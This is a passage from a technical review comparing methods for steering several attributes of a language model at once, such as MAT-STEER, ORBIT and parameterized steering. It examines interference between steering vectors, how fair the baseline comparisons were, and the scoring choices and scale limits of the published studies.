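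Another test compares MAT-STEER with steering every token equally, which would measure the value of the gates more directly. MAT-STEER leads by 3.9 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on Toxigen and 0.6 on BBQ. However, the size of the lead is unreliable because the table seems to mix two models. Its caption names Llama-3.1-8B, but the scores for the unsteered model are those of Qwen2.5-7B, and two of the three scores for steering every token are identical to ITI's on Qwen.

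Ogasawara and colleagues provide better evidence on overlap by testing attributes in pairs. The table shows how much the score for wealth-seeking varied as they changed the strength of a second attribute. Lower values mean less interference. In the parameterized column, they set wealth-seeking before the second attribute.

| Second attribute | Cosine | Addition | Parameterized | Orthogonal parameterized |
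|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

With plain addition, nearly orthogonal vectors interfered only about a quarter less than vectors with a cosine of 0.73. Most of the interference must therefore come from something other than the angle, such as the total size of the shift or the response of later layers. The comparison is imperfect because the second attributes differ in more than their angle. Setting the activation's position along a vector, instead of adding a distance, roughly halved the interference in every row, and orthogonalizing the vectors as well made almost no difference.

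Both sides can cite this result as support. Setting the hidden state's position along a fixed direction needs no training, which suits supporters of careful combination. But the size of the shift depends on the hidden state, as supporters of input-dependent steering recommend.

Kang and colleagues suspect that vectors have to be nearly orthogonal to combine well, but they tested only three attributes, and the pairs differed in much more than their angle. A cleaner experiment would keep one pair of attributes and change only the overlap. If $u_1$ is the first direction and $v_2$ the second vector, researchers could use

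$$v_2(\lambda) = v_2 - \lambda\,(v_2 \cdot u_1)\,u_1$$

and raise $\lambda$ from 0, which keeps the whole overlap, to 1, which removes it. At each step they would rescale $v_2(\lambda)$ so that it has the same effect on its own attribute when used alone. Running the series with and without gates, and scoring both attributes each time, would show whether orthogonality still helps once the gates are in place.

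### Whether the comparisons are fair

A new method can look better than it is if the older methods it is compared with are poorly tuned. Nguyen and colleagues tuned MAT-STEER by searching layers 10 to 22 and a grid of 121 penalty-weight settings. They left ITI and the other steering baselines at their original settings and trained them on pooled data. The comparison therefore doesn't test the first view's recommendation to build and tune a separate vector for each attribute and then combine them.

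Ghasemi and colleagues gave the linear baseline a fairer test by tuning CAA's strength for each combination of attributes. But all the vectors in a combination shared that strength, so the tuning could not strengthen a weak vector relative to a strong one. ORBIT's gates adjust this balance at each token.

Only Kang and colleagues chose a layer and a strength for each attribute, but they did not compare the result with any other steering method. In their test of three attributes at once, they measured conciseness by comparing the length of every model's answers with that of answers from a steered Llama-3.1-8B, so a model that naturally writes less could count as concise without being steered towards conciseness.

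Supporters of learned gates can reply that a fair comparison should count the effort of tuning. With five possible strengths for each of five attributes, there are 3,125 combinations to try. Kang and colleagues avoided this by tuning each attribute separately, which takes only 20 trials per attribute. This doesn't always work, because separately tuned vectors can still interfere when applied together.

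The studies also differ in whether they include prompting, the simplest alternative to steering. Kang and colleagues tried three wordings of each instruction and combined the best ones, and prompting generally did best on language and conciseness. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model worked examples but no written instructions. Neither Ghasemi and colleagues nor Ogasawara and colleagues list prompting among their baselines. Steering could be useful alongside a prompt. Adding worked examples to MAT-STEER raised its BBQ score from 60.3 to 63.5, but raised its other two scores by less than a point.

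The choice of score matters too, because an average can hide a loss on one attribute. In the HelpSteer comparisons, the answer with the higher average rating wins. Here are two invented answers, rated from 0 to 4:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

Answer A wins although it is less helpful, less correct and less coherent. Ghasemi and colleagues got a similar result when they combined three tones on Llama-3.1-8B. CAA had a higher average rating than ORBIT (5.74 versus 5.65), but CAA's geometric gain was negative while ORBIT's was positive.

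Scoring a method by its worst attribute would reveal such losses. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the rating for attribute $k$, the score is

$$\min_k \Delta_k$$

This measure, the lowest change across attributes, is biased downwards when ratings are noisy. If steering has no effect on three attributes and each measured change is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the three changes averages about −0.85. With five attributes, it averages about −1.16. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the same measure from repeated unsteered runs.

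Kang and colleagues' harmonic mean also penalizes a low score on one attribute, but they average each measure over all answers before combining the measures. If half the answers were in German at full length and the other half in English at a tenth of the length, the language score would be 0.5 and the conciseness score 0.45. With perfect relevance, the harmonic mean would be 0.57, even though no answer was both German and short.

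A fairer test would give every method the same examples and the same number of trial settings, and include a well-written prompt for comparison. It would report the share of answers that reach a minimum score on every attribute. If separately tuned vectors performed nearly as well as the gated methods under these conditions, much of the published advantage of gates would be due to tuning.

### How far the results reach

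Most of the evidence comes from small models and few attributes. In the table, "tuned addition" refers to the experiments by Kang and colleagues, and the first row refers to those by van der Weij and colleagues.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Attributes at once | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged or separately injected CAA vectors | 7B | 5 | Two-option questions |
| MAT-STEER | 7–8B | 3 to 5 | Multiple choice, GPT-4o |
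| K-Steering | 3–7B | Up to 3 | Hidden-state classifier, GPT-4o-mini |
| ORBIT | 3–8B | Up to 5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Parameterized steering | 7–8B | 2 or 3 | Two-option questions, GPT-5-mini |
| Tuned addition | 8–70B | 2 or 3 | Classifiers, answer length, Qwen3-8B |

In this group, only the experiments on tuned addition used models above 8 billion parameters. They showed no steady trend with model size for language and conciseness, and they don't show whether gates become more or less useful as models grow.

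The steered models are also older than the tools used with them. Ogasawara and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a Llama 2 model from 2023, while the warmth examples were generated by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. Steering requires access to hidden states, so outside researchers can use only models with published weights.

There is even less evidence for four or five attributes. Ghasemi and colleagues extended ORBIT to all five tones on one model. ORBIT scored 4.90 out of 10 against 4.58 for CAA, but its coherence was lower (81.6 against 87.2). There is only one combination of all five tones, and it includes both "concise" and "expert", so this result is weak evidence about five attributes in general.

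Other groups have rerun some of the methods, usually while proposing a competitor, and their results often disagree with the originals. Ghasemi and colleagues tested MAT-STEER on character traits with Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the average rating for pairs of traits only from 1.42 to 1.51, while CAA reached 2.04 and ORBIT 3.08, though MAT-STEER kept the text as coherent as it was without steering. The traits tested included deception and evil, which are very different from the truthfulness and low toxicity that MAT-STEER was originally trained for.

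K-Steering did worse in the rerun than in the original study. CAA scored higher than K-Steering in 17 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of attributes, and the two tied in the other. Oozeer and colleagues had found K-Steering ahead in most of their original tests, some of which used the same tones and the same Llama-3.2-3B model. The rerun used a classifier with 128 units per hidden layer instead of 256. It also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the text, whereas the original scores came mostly from a classifier applied to hidden states. Either difference could explain part of the reversal.

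Ogasawara and colleagues tried to replicate the MAT-STEER experiments but could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code. They instead compared their own improvements with the published ones:

| Benchmark | MAT-STEER | Orthogonal parameterized |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 51.8 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 69.5 |
| Toxigen | 48.1 → 57.6 | 89.0 → 95.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.9 → 61.9 | 63.0 → 78.5 |

The two methods' starting scores are too far apart to compare their gains directly. On Toxigen, MAT-STEER gained more points but removed less than a fifth of the initial errors, while the method of Ogasawara and colleagues removed more than half. The test format is the more likely cause of the gap in starting scores, since Ogasawara and colleagues rebuilt every benchmark as two-option questions. Their use of an instruction-tuned model doesn't explain it, because the chat model tested by Nguyen and colleagues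 also started at only 50.0 on Toxigen.

A replication would be more decisive if a group with no method of its own to promote compared tuned addition, parameterized steering and a gated method on the same models. The comparison would cover models from 8 to 70 billion parameters and one to five compatible attributes, with people checking the automated ratings. The gated method's lead should grow as attributes are added if interference depends mainly on the input, but stay small at every number of attributes if poor tuning explains most of the published gap.
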